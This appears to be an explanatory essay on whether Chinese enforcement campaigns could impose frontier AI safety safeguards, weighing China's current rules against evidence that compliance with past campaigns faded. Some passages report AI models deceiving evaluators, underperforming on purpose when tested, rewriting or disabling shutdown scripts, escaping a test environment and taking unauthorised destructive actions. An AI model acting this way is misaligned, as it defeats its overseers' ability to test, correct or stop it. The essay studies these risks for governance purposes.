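# Could China enforce frontier AI safety rules through enforcement campaigns?

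## Enforcement campaigns and the AI safety rules China has

An enforcement campaign (专项行动, "special action") is a time-limited drive in which Chinese agencies, on orders from higher authorities, concentrate on a named set of violations and report the results. Chinese regulators have run campaigns against unsafe coal mines, counterfeit food, polluting factories and illegal lending. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of the internet and generative AI, runs a recurring series of campaigns called Qinglang (清朗, "Clear and Bright"), which in 2026 included one on AI.

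Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers, developers and governments worry that such models could bring catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or comparable damage. This could happen through AI-assisted weapons, large cyberattacks or a loss of control (失控), in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Some people expect that an enforcement campaign could quickly make Chinese developers guard against these risks. Others expect a burst of visible compliance that soon fades, and still others think routine regulation and the companies' own policies will matter more. No Chinese agency had run a campaign on catastrophic AI risk by early December 2026, so all three views are based on campaigns about other things and on what the present rules would let an inspector demand.

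### How a campaign runs

A campaign usually starts with a signal from the leadership, such as a speech by Xi Jinping, a Politburo study session, a phrase in a Party document or a handwritten instruction on an accident report. Ministries that had left the problem alone then know their superiors will ask about it.

Agencies then publish a joint notice that lists the violations, the kinds of firms covered, the dates and how the agencies will divide the work. On 25 January 2019, for example, the CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation announced a year-long campaign against mobile apps that collected personal data illegally.

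Firms first get a chance to inspect themselves against a checklist, fix the problems they find and report back. In the app drive, an expert working group published a self-assessment guide in March 2019. In April 2021, days after it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, the market regulator called in 34 internet platforms, gave them a month to inspect themselves and had them publish pledges to obey the law.

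The agencies then inspect companies and summon executives to formal talks (约谈), where officials tell them what to correct and by when. A summons is not a penalty, and officials need much less legal ground for one than for a fine. The agencies also publicise some cases and name the companies, partly so that firms that haven't been inspected will correct themselves too. When the campaign ends, the agencies report how many apps were removed, accounts closed and companies fined. These totals don't show how many violations are left.

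In the app drive, the four agencies filled in the detail of the rules while the campaign was running, which matters for AI. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 already set out the basic duty, but the agencies did not issue their list of what counted as illegal collection until the end of November 2019, ten months after the launch.

Routine enforcement, by contrast, goes on all year through filings, inspections, penalties and courts, without special mobilisation. For generative AI its main instrument is filing (备案), the registration and security assessment that public-facing services must complete. By June 2025 developers had registered 401 generative models with the CAC, according to SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standards. Campaigns mostly use the same statutes as routine enforcement, but add a deadline, extra staff and pressure from senior officials for a result. Lawyers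 see some change in routine enforcement too. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes a shift in 2026 from writing rules to active supervision.

The agencies that would sign a notice on frontier AI can only be inferred, but the candidates are fairly clear. The CAC handles filings and led work on the main generative AI rules. MIIT oversees the software and telecoms industries, and its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models. The Ministry of Public Security investigates cybercrime. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, promotes the AI industry and has become the agency that speaks publicly about the planned AI law. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafts China's main AI safety standards and frameworks but cannot punish anyone. The China AI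 Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions launched in February 2025, cannot punish anyone either. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States.

### Frontier safeguards, and a word with two meanings

A frontier safeguard is any measure against catastrophic risk: a capability test, a release condition, a security measure or a limit on development. A testing duty might require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, such as the ability to help an untrained person make a pathogen. A release condition might require staged release, where the developer first offers a model through a controlled service and publishes its weights (the model's parameters) later, or never. Staging matters because nobody can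 recall open weights, which anyone may download and run. Staged release already happens in China, though there is no known legal duty to do it. A September 2026 brief in *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covered a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3. A limit on development would go further and forbid some systems outright, such as one that improves itself without human researchers.

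Official Chinese statements on AI safety are hard to interpret because the word 安全 (ānquán) means both "safety" and "security". The official English on the cover of the committee's newest framework translates it as "Safety" in the title, *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The 安全 risks listed in the framework include made-up answers, models that deceive their testers, and foreign export controls on chips.

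The word 安全 also covers politics. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft standard on training data under the title *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. The translators note that "safety and security" in the standard includes people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. An official who promises stricter AI 安全 may therefore be talking about bioweapons, leaked phone numbers or criticism of the leadership.

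For example, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标* (2026), the NDRC official Wang Ruomeng told a press conference on 3 November 2026 that there had been several AI 安全 (safety or security) incidents around the world that year, and that a Chinese model had helped to handle an international emergency. The wording could refer to cyberattacks, runaway agents or data leaks. The specific violation described in a document is therefore a better guide to what it covers than the word 安全.

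### The rules as of December 2026

China has no single AI law. Its rules are spread across statutes, ministry measures, standards and pledges, which vary widely in legal force.

| Instrument | Date | Status | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Binding | Filing and inspection of public services; no frontier test |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Passed October 2025 | Binding, but its AI article puts no duty on developers | General promise of risk monitoring |
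| AI ethics review measures | April 2026 | Binding, on trial | Committee review before a project starts |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 | September 2024, 2025, 2026 | Recommended | Describes loss of control, misuse and AI cyberattacks |
| TC260 emergency-response guidelines | September 2025 | Recommended | Brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks |
| Developers' safety commitments | December 2024, July 2025 | Voluntary | General pledges on testing and risk management |

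The rules that inspectors use most directly are the Interim Measures, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. A provider whose public service can shape opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the CAC. The tests required for filing mostly cover content. Officials may inspect a provider, which must then explain where its training data came from, how staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works. Officials can punish violations under existing laws. If those laws contain no applicable penalty, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

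The Measures' narrow scope limits their use against catastrophic risk. They cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a dangerous system and run it internally without having to file anything. They also don't cover publishing a model's weights. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a group of Chinese legal scholars and industry experts made this point in the journal *Science*, writing that Chinese rules concentrate on service providers and exempt research and open-sourcing. The group, which included the lead drafters of two model AI laws and an employee of the developer DeepSeek, also mentioned possible "extreme risks" from misuse of open models and proposed more caution at the frontier.

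China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. The new Article 20, in the chapter on support and promotion, commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. Concordia AI read the article as a policy signal that places no new binding obligations on developers. That seems right, since every sentence in it describes what the government will do. AI companies must still follow the law's older rules for all network operators, which include protecting systems against intrusion and reporting security incidents.

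One binding set of rules does cover AI development. On 2 April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions issued measures on AI ethics review (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026). Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they go ahead, or hire an outside service centre to do it. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. The draft had asked for a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final text omits those words. CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, summarises the purpose of the reviews as confirming that the technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine the Party-led social order.

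Under the rules, a committee could stop a project over a catastrophic risk, but it is unclear how often one would. The committee belongs to the company or to a contractor the company pays, and two state bodies are still planning the standards for assessing risks and qualifying reviewers. An inspector could easily check that a committee exists, but it would be much harder to check that it asked the right questions.

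#### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials write most openly about catastrophic risk in TC260's framework. The first version, released in September 2024, included what Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* called "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, classified risks more finely and added principles for grading them (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Its drafters acknowledged that open-source foundation models make it easier for criminals to train malicious models, and proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread from the open-source ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found this remedy "unsatisfying" but thought the acknowledgement significant.

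TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on 14 September 2026. TC260 drew it up under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface states that AI has begun to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and raises the question of whether the technology will outrun human prediction and control. The framework lists models that hide their real abilities, deceive evaluators and refuse instructions. A separate box describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, did worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The framework also notes that users can strip the safety mechanisms out of open models and that the developer cannot repair every copy.

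The committee's principles include keeping AI under human control at all times and research into shared norms on catastrophic risk. The same passage lists promoting AI innovation as the first priority, so it could be used to justify either a strict campaign or none.

In CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the state broadcaster's interviewer called the framework a guiding document rather than a compulsory law. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng agreed but added that regulators can measure companies against it. In a second broadcast, CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described how this might work, with self-assessment by companies, checks by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by the regulator. These steps are already close to the middle stage of an enforcement campaign. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre,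 said in the same broadcast that China still lacks regular professional testing of how well a model's safety guardrails hold.

The framework is also a rather coarse standard for inspections. It grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use, among other things. An inspector checking a company would want to know which models must undergo which tests, and what result should stop a release.

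Nonbinding documents have become compulsory in practice before. In February 2024 TC260 published basic security requirements for generative AI services as a technical document with no legal force. But the CAC judged filings by it, so providers that wanted to launch could not ignore it. The CAC could in principle treat parts of Framework 3.0 the same way. It has relied on TC260 before. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written when version 2.0 came out, the CAC had not hurried to issue new binding law and kept its influence through TC260's annual updates.

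#### Emergency guidelines and company pledges

TC260 released its guidelines for AI emergency response on 22 September 2025. They sort incidents into three types (harmful content, data security and cyberattacks) and four levels of severity. The level depends on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the social harm. The top level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Under the guidelines, a company should prepare plans and drills, monitor its models, contain an incident by suspending the service or retraining the model, notify the regulator and review what went wrong. Concordia AI found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to other dangerous misuse or to loss of control. An engineer whose model copied itself to an outside server would have to report the event under a category meant for something else. The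 reporting channels could still be useful, since companies could use them to report worse incidents as well as data leaks.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers signed a set of AI safety commitments through an industry alliance tied to CAICT. They pledged, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks and be more open about their safety work. A revised framework of commitments followed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and no agency can fine a signatory for breaking one. They are also so general that a breach would be hard to prove.

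A frontier safety policy is more specific, because in it a developer commits in advance to particular precautions once its models reach defined capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers that had published one. None is Chinese, although the Beijing developer Zhipu had signed an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024 to write one. DeepSeek now has its own risk policy.

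### Draft laws and planned standards

Chinese officials have moved towards and away from a comprehensive AI law for some years. According to Chambers, a legal guide, legislators turned from earlier plans for a standalone law towards work within existing statutes. In 2026 officials again promised progress. Justice minister He Rong said at the legislature's annual session in the spring that the government would speed up *research* on AI legislation. On 31 July the NDRC undertook to speed up the legislative process for the AI Law itself, according to the title of IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, and on safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). None of these reports gives a date for a bill.

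The November remarks drew attention abroad. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, relays a description of the planned standards as among the most comprehensive efforts to stop AI escaping human control, and names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as companies they would probably cover. In Caixin, Wang himself spoke of data, computing power, algorithms and key applications, and of 安全 standards over the full life cycle, but did not mention catastrophe. Covering the "full life cycle" would be a real change if it included training and internal use, which the Interim Measures do not cover, but there is no text yet to show whether it will.

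Scholars have meanwhile written their own drafts. One, translated by CSET, would require developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up human supervision. Nanjing University's version of April 2026 is a 13-page "basic law" that lists prohibited uses and high-risk activities and leaves most of the detail to later regulations. Scholars at Zhejiang University added another draft in October. Concordia AI reports that in April 2026 state media published two articles opposing a unified law, one on the ground that conditions were "not ripe". The objection was that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

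China may issue AI safety standards sooner than statutes, and frontier risk has been gaining priority in standards work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that around the end of 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank still ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which for the first time tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. By July the authorities had started on a state-led benchmark for large models, though Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, gave data leaks and hallucinations as examples of the problems the benchmark targets. A testing duty needs a benchmark, but it also needs someone to order companies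 to take the test and decide what happens to those that fail.

### What a campaign could enforce today

If the leadership ordered a campaign on catastrophic AI risk next month, inspectors would find no binding general duty to run dangerous-capability evaluations, no general condition on releasing open weights, and no general limit on how capable a model may be. The new AI export controls might affect some transfers of models abroad, but Concordia AI judged them in October 2026 to be "not the end of open weight".

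Officials could use campaigns to enforce some related duties. They could check that every AI service open to the public has filed with regulators, demand an account of its training data and algorithm, and suspend it in a serious case. They could ask each laboratory to show that it has an ethics committee and records of its reviews. Under the Cybersecurity Law, they could investigate unreported incidents and poor protection against intruders. Those security duties probably extend some protection to the computers that store unreleased model weights, though this is an inference, since lawmakers wrote them with ordinary networks in mind. They are also the closest thing in force to a security measure for frontier models.

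Regulators could also press developers to take safety steps that no written rule requires. The CAC could summon a dozen developers, give them Framework 3.0 as a checklist, ask them to inspect themselves within a month and have them publish new pledges, much as the market regulator did with the 34 platforms in 2021. A company that depends on the CAC for its next filing would find it hard to refuse. But the CAC could not lawfully fine a developer for skipping a bioweapons test, because under the Administrative Penalty Law a penalty without a legal basis is void.

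That basis does not have to be an act of the legislature, because ministries can write their own rules, enforceable with warnings, public criticism and limited fines. They can also do so fairly quickly. The Interim Measures took effect in 2023, four months after the public draft. The rules on AI companions took about seven months, from a draft in December 2025 to taking effect on 15 July 2026. A rule on frontier testing would have to answer harder questions than either of these did: which models it covers, which tests count, what result blocks a release, and whether it applies to models that the developer never offers to the public.

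## The view that a campaign could impose safeguards quickly

Chinese agencies can write a missing rule quickly once their superiors want one, so gaps in current law don't settle whether a campaign could work. China has few frontier developers, and all of them need officials' goodwill. The CAC already makes them test models before launch, and the leadership has asked for early warning and emergency response on AI. Optimists therefore argue that developers lack frontier safeguards mainly because no senior official has insisted on them, and that senior officials use campaigns to make such demands.

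Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), researchers at Chinese, British and American universities, give the fullest version of the argument in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They argue for a permanent duty rather than a campaign, so their case needs an extra step to support a campaign.

### A small industry within easy reach

A campaign on frontier AI would have to reach far fewer firms than a drive against unsafe mines or illegal apps, which must reach thousands, often through local officials who would rather leave them alone. A Concordia AI survey that Zhang and colleagues cite covered 13 Chinese developers, few enough for officials to meet with all at once, and officials already hold meetings of this kind. In July 2026 Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) attended talks with the authorities about limiting foreign access to China's best models,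 according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

The companies have good reasons to cooperate. They need the CAC to accept their filings, and the government may also be their investor, supplier or customer. A law review article that Zhang and colleagues cite describes a tension between these roles, since a state that invests in a company may not want to regulate it strictly. But the same roles give officials many ways to put pressure on a company without fining it.

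In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. Within days DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to a state-linked social media account quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). This shows how fast companies can respond, but it was an easy test of obedience because registering let them carry on with what they were already doing.

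The other case concerned OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments early in the year. In February, an MIIT vulnerability database warned that the agent might take unauthorised actions. In March, the national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or production data. By then, regulators were already restricting its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, according to Zhang and colleagues. So officials can react within weeks to an AI system that acts against its user's wishes. But here they were restricting users who already answered to the state, which is easier than changing how a private company develops a model.

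### What developers already have to test

The main precedent for a testing duty is the content-security regime. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out the regime's methods. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, but it is meant to support filing. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped to draft it.

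The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets, and seven violate other people's rights, including their rights to privacy, reputation and health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers, which matter most in services such as medical information.

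Testing begins with the training data. A developer samples each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer then filters the data. In the reference method for checking the filtered data, staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must be clean.

To test the model itself, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might draw out bad answers. It needs at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others, and the developer must update it every month. Testers judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 of the questions by hand. They also use keywords and automatic classifiers to judge answers to at least 1,000 questions. In both checks, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

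In a separate test, the model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer have to include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political. The 90 percent mark is in the main text of the standard, while the refusal marks are in an appendix of reference methods.

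Developers must also watch for malicious inputs after launch and reassess a model after an important update. They can do much of this work themselves, but regulators and outside testers can use the same methods to check it. CSET, which translated the standard, was unsure how far officials could enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models often. Even so, because of the regime, developers now have test teams, question banks and records, and are used to sending results to the state.

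### How catastrophic risk could be added

The 31 risks don't include biological, chemical or cyberattack capabilities. A regulator could perhaps stretch "endangering national security" to cover a recipe for nerve gas. The test would then show whether the model usually refuses to give the recipe, but not whether it is capable of producing one.

TC260 came closer in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document that preceded the standard. The document directed providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It contained no test for any of these risks. Zhang and colleagues count the passage as a precedent for their proposal, but it is an awkward one because TC260 left it out of the 2025 standard, which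 is more authoritative.

Putting it back would be procedurally simple. Kwan Yee Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk about Concordia AI's research, pointed out that regulators who became worried about biological weapons could ask developers to cover them in the self-assessment they already submit. Zhang and colleagues make a more detailed proposal. Developers must already prepare documents, including records of their training data and a plan for monitoring the service, and their models must pass content tests. The proposal would add a frontier safety policy to the documents and dangerous-capability evaluations to the tests. The CAC would approve the filing only if both were in order.

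They suggest that regulators might require the frontier risk tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, has already built. For biology, the laboratory's risk framework draws on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which tests biological research skills. Work on cyberattacks has also begun. In November 2025 CAICT reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code. Regulators would still have to decide which results are too dangerous, or let each developer set its own thresholds, as California's 2025 frontier AI law does.

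The history of the content tests gives some idea of the time needed. TC260 released a draft of its technical document in October 2023 and the final version less than five months later, at the end of February 2024. The national standard came out 14 months after that and took effect after another six. A campaign meant to impose safeguards quickly would therefore start with a technical document and leave the national standard for later.

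### Safety policies as emergency planning

Zhang and colleagues also want developers to have safety policies, because a test result is of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. They fit these policies into a system Chinese officials already know. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs of one, containing it and rescuing people, and repairing the damage. TC260 uses the same phases in its AI emergency guidelines.

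A frontier safety policy would mainly help with the first two phases, prevention and monitoring. For prevention, a developer might commit in writing to withhold any model that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, and to guard its weights more closely. For monitoring, the developer would test new models at set intervals to see how close they are to that threshold. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the China Earthquake Administration's monitoring for tremors. If a model crossed the threshold, the developer would already know which precautions to take. The later phases also need other measures, such as cutting off access to a dangerous model, reporting the incident and investigating it without looking for someone to blame.

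The political argument is that China's leadership has already asked for safeguards of this kind. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the things that need monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues take the list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. This may read too much into it, since "AI security" could also mean data leaks. Later statements are clearer about control. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and guidelines from May 2026 call on developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the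 risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Kodama has separately argued, more bluntly, that Chinese regulators have both the authority and the capacity to require safety policies and dangerous-capability tests. Kodama reasons that China's content rules are much more demanding than European or American rules on catastrophic risk, so a state that can enforce the content rules can also enforce rules on catastrophic risk. The CAC does have the authority to write a new rule or refuse a filing, but today's rules don't let it fine developers for lacking these policies or tests.

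Since Kodama wrote, DeepSeek has adopted such a policy. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the summary DeepSeek released on 3 December 2026 covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Other developers would now find it harder to tell an official that they can't write such a policy.

### From a permanent duty to a campaign

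A permanent duty would apply to every new model, whereas a campaign has an end date. Zhang and colleagues' argument supports a campaign only if developers and regulators already know how to do what is needed and lack only a strong enough reason to do it now. Pressure from above can give them a reason within weeks, but training biologists and developing reliable tests takes much longer.

If the premise is true, a campaign could plausibly run as follows. In the first month, the CAC and MIIT tell the dozen or so developers to write safety policies and name the staff responsible. TC260 adapts the Shanghai laboratory's tests and publishes a technical document by the fifth month, about as fast as it worked in 2023 and 2024. The developers run the tests and report the results, and the CAC delays new filings from any that haven't done so. Within eight or nine months, every frontier developer in China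 has a policy and a first set of results. Meanwhile, the ministries draft a rule that would keep these requirements in place after the campaign.

There is some evidence that the knowledge exists. The signatories of the December 2024 safety commitments promised to assess models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results. But only three of the 13 developers in Concordia AI's survey had published any results of risk evaluations. This could be because the others gave it low priority or because they had no results worth publishing. Kodama put the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art dangerous-capability tests internally at less than one in five.

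### Banned speech and dangerous capabilities

The comparison with content security is weakest on testing. Officials can list the speech they want to ban, developers can turn the list into keywords and prompts, and almost any trained employee can judge whether an answer breaks the rules. But only a specialist can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, and even correct advice may add little to what a textbook offers. To find out, researchers run human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than with other tools. Such a study needs participants, experts and a safe substitute for the dangerous task, and it is hard to repeat for every update. Ng noted in 2024 that China lacked concrete testing requirements for these risks, and the state-led benchmark that Chen described in July 2026 targeted more ordinary problems.

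The pass marks would also need to be far stricter for a weapons test. One offensive answer in ten may be tolerable in a chatbot that censors can correct later. But suppose a model gives usable instructions for a weapon one time in ten and otherwise refuses. It would meet a 90 percent mark, yet if each attempt is independent, a user who asks ten times has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting the instructions at least once. At a 95 percent mark, 20 attempts give the user nearly the same chance.

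The results also depend on how testers set up the model. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them. A developer that could choose the conditions would prefer to report the 12 percent. The content standard partly addresses this by applying the 90 percent mark to the model's direct output, before any filter has changed it. Liu reports that DeepSeek will also test models meant for open release without the guardrails of its online service. Even this may not be enough for open weights, since anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing.

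A dangerous capability may also go unnoticed. Millions of users see a chatbot's political mistakes, and some complain, but a model that could help make a pathogen may give no sign of it until someone with bad intentions asks in the right way. If testers ask the wrong questions, the model looks safe, and a developer rushing to finish a campaign has little reason to test it again. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got past the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The 31 content risks would not have led anyone to look for that behaviour.

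Supporters of a campaign can still reasonably reply that some safeguards don't depend on difficult tests. Officials could order developers to keep the weights of their strongest new models private for six months, and anyone online could check whether they had obeyed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the government could stop such releases, by legal or other means. This may be the frontier safeguard that a campaign could impose fastest. However, the order would also hold back harmless models, because officials would not know which ones to allow without the expert tests.

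## The view that campaigns bring brief and visible compliance

Sceptics argue that a campaign would give Chinese developers a strong enough reason to test their models for only a few months, even if such a reason is all they lack and they already know how to run the tests. They expect developers to write safety policies, run some tests and postpone a few launches while officials publish the totals, then go back to their old practices when the campaign ends and officials turn to something else. Nobody can check this prediction on frontier AI yet, but researchers have measured what happened after Chinese campaigns against air pollution and during political meetings, when officials briefly tighten control of mines and factories. Relapse was common but not universal.

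### Countable targets and patient firms

*Regulating Land and Pollution in China* (van Rooij, 2006) traces a 2004 campaign against illegal land use in three villages near the city of Kunming. The villages had illegally leased farmland to private companies for years. The district government then announced that campaign results would count in officials' performance reviews. Village leaders who had said weeks earlier that the leases were legal began reporting them as violations, and all three villages met the July deadline.

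However, the district had mostly asked companies to apply for the approvals they lacked and pay the fees. Most could then stay, so the campaign did little to protect farmland. More than two thirds of the companies in the richest village reportedly could not afford the fees, which were announced in November. One village leader told van Rooij that they "must and will find a way around the campaign". The fieldwork ended before anyone knew whether they had found one.

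Officials running an AI campaign would also need results they can count, such as the number of developers with a safety policy. They can't count the disasters a policy prevents. If the target were for every developer to have a policy by June, a company could meet it by writing down what it already does. Officials' short postings add to the problem. Eaton and Kostka (2014), who studied local leaders in Shanxi province, found that officials who had to show results before their next move chose highly visible projects and often neglected long, complicated ones. Building a reliable test for biological weapons risk is a long, complicated project, and the public wouldn't see its success.

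Companies compare the cost of changing permanently with the cost of lying low until a campaign ends. During a campaign, an AI developer could make its chatbot refuse more questions, delay a launch and send the regulator a long report without changing how it trains its next model. Companies that have seen several campaigns come and go have good reason to lie low, because it costs less. Some cryptocurrency miners did this after the 2021 ban by continuing to mine in secret.

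### What happened after earlier campaigns

In August 1996 the central government ordered local governments to shut 15 types of small polluting factory by the end of September. Local governments reported more than 60,000 closures. According to van Rooij, about 30 percent of the closed factories later reopened, and a journalist found one paper mill running again opposite a police station. A parallel drive gave larger factories until the end of 2000 to meet emission standards. About 15 percent of them stopped using their pollution equipment after the drive ended.

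According to these figures, most of the small factories stayed shut and most of the large ones kept their equipment running, although the figures are often cited as evidence of failure. They may be unreliable, because local governments both carried out the campaign and reported on it, and national inspectors who tried to check the reports met obstruction.

*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) used better data, with hourly sulphur dioxide readings from the air monitor nearest each of 973 coal power plants in 89 cities. Between the end of 2015 and late 2017, central inspection teams spent about a month in each province, investigating polluters and the local officials who were supposed to control them. The study compared plants in cities under inspection with similar plants in cities that the teams had not yet reached. Since every province was inspected and the timing had little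 to do with how dirty its air was, the difference between the two groups is a fairly good measure of the inspections' effect.

Sulphur dioxide near the plants fell by 25 to 27 percent during the inspections. Most of that improvement disappeared within two to three months after the inspectors left, or all of it according to the 2020 estimates. The official results looked much better, as inspectors had punished over 29,000 companies, imposed 1.4 billion yuan in fines and held almost 18,000 officials accountable.

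The relapse is a problem for supporters of an AI campaign because the power plants met the supporters' main condition. The plants cut sulphur dioxide mainly with scrubbers, which clean exhaust gas. They knew how to use scrubbers, but by one estimate running one cost about a quarter of a generator's profit margin. Karplus and Wu conclude that the inspections temporarily changed the plants' incentives and taught them nothing new. The central government had automatic monitors and could presumably see pollution rising again, so the problem was not a lack of information in Beijing either. An AI regulator with excellent tests could likewise see developers relapse and not act.

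Plants owned by the central government relapsed fastest, probably because city officials had little power over companies that outranked them. Frontier AI developers are mostly private, but several are important to national industrial plans, and a junior official may be just as reluctant to confront them.

Officials particularly want to avoid bad news around the "two sessions" (两会), the yearly meetings of legislatures and political advisory bodies. In *The impact of political cycle*, Nie, Jiang and Wang (2013) used monthly provincial data on coal mines from 2000 to 2010 and found significantly fewer accidents and casualties during local sessions. The mines seem to have achieved this by producing less coal, without becoming any safer. The drop was larger in provinces with more media exposure, and where the vice governor responsible for safety might stay on for another term.

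A developer that postpones its next model until a campaign ends would be doing much the same as those mines, but the benefit would probably be smaller. If fewer miners die during a month-long campaign, those lives are saved even if the mines are just as dangerous afterwards. But if a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights a month late, people can still misuse them for years, and the delay helps only if someone used the month to prepare defences.

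Officials also tend to clean up what people can see. *Political Blue Sky* (Shi, Shi and Guo, 2020) examined daily air quality in 319 cities from late 2013 to mid-2018. The air quality index, where a higher number means dirtier air, was about 4.5 percent lower during the local "two sessions" political meetings. The improvement came mainly from the pollutants that cause visible haze. Nitrogen dioxide and ozone, which the public can't see, did not fall significantly. After the meetings, the air got much worse. An earlier study of 189 cities, described in BIV's *How China's quick blue sky fixes make pollution worse*, found the index 4.8 percent lower during the meetings and 8.2 percent higher in the five days after.

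A chatbot's public answers would be the AI equivalent of visible haze. A model's ability to plan a cyberattack, or a company's internal use of an unreleased model, is harder to see, like ozone. A campaign could therefore make chatbots noticeably more cautious without reducing the worst risks.

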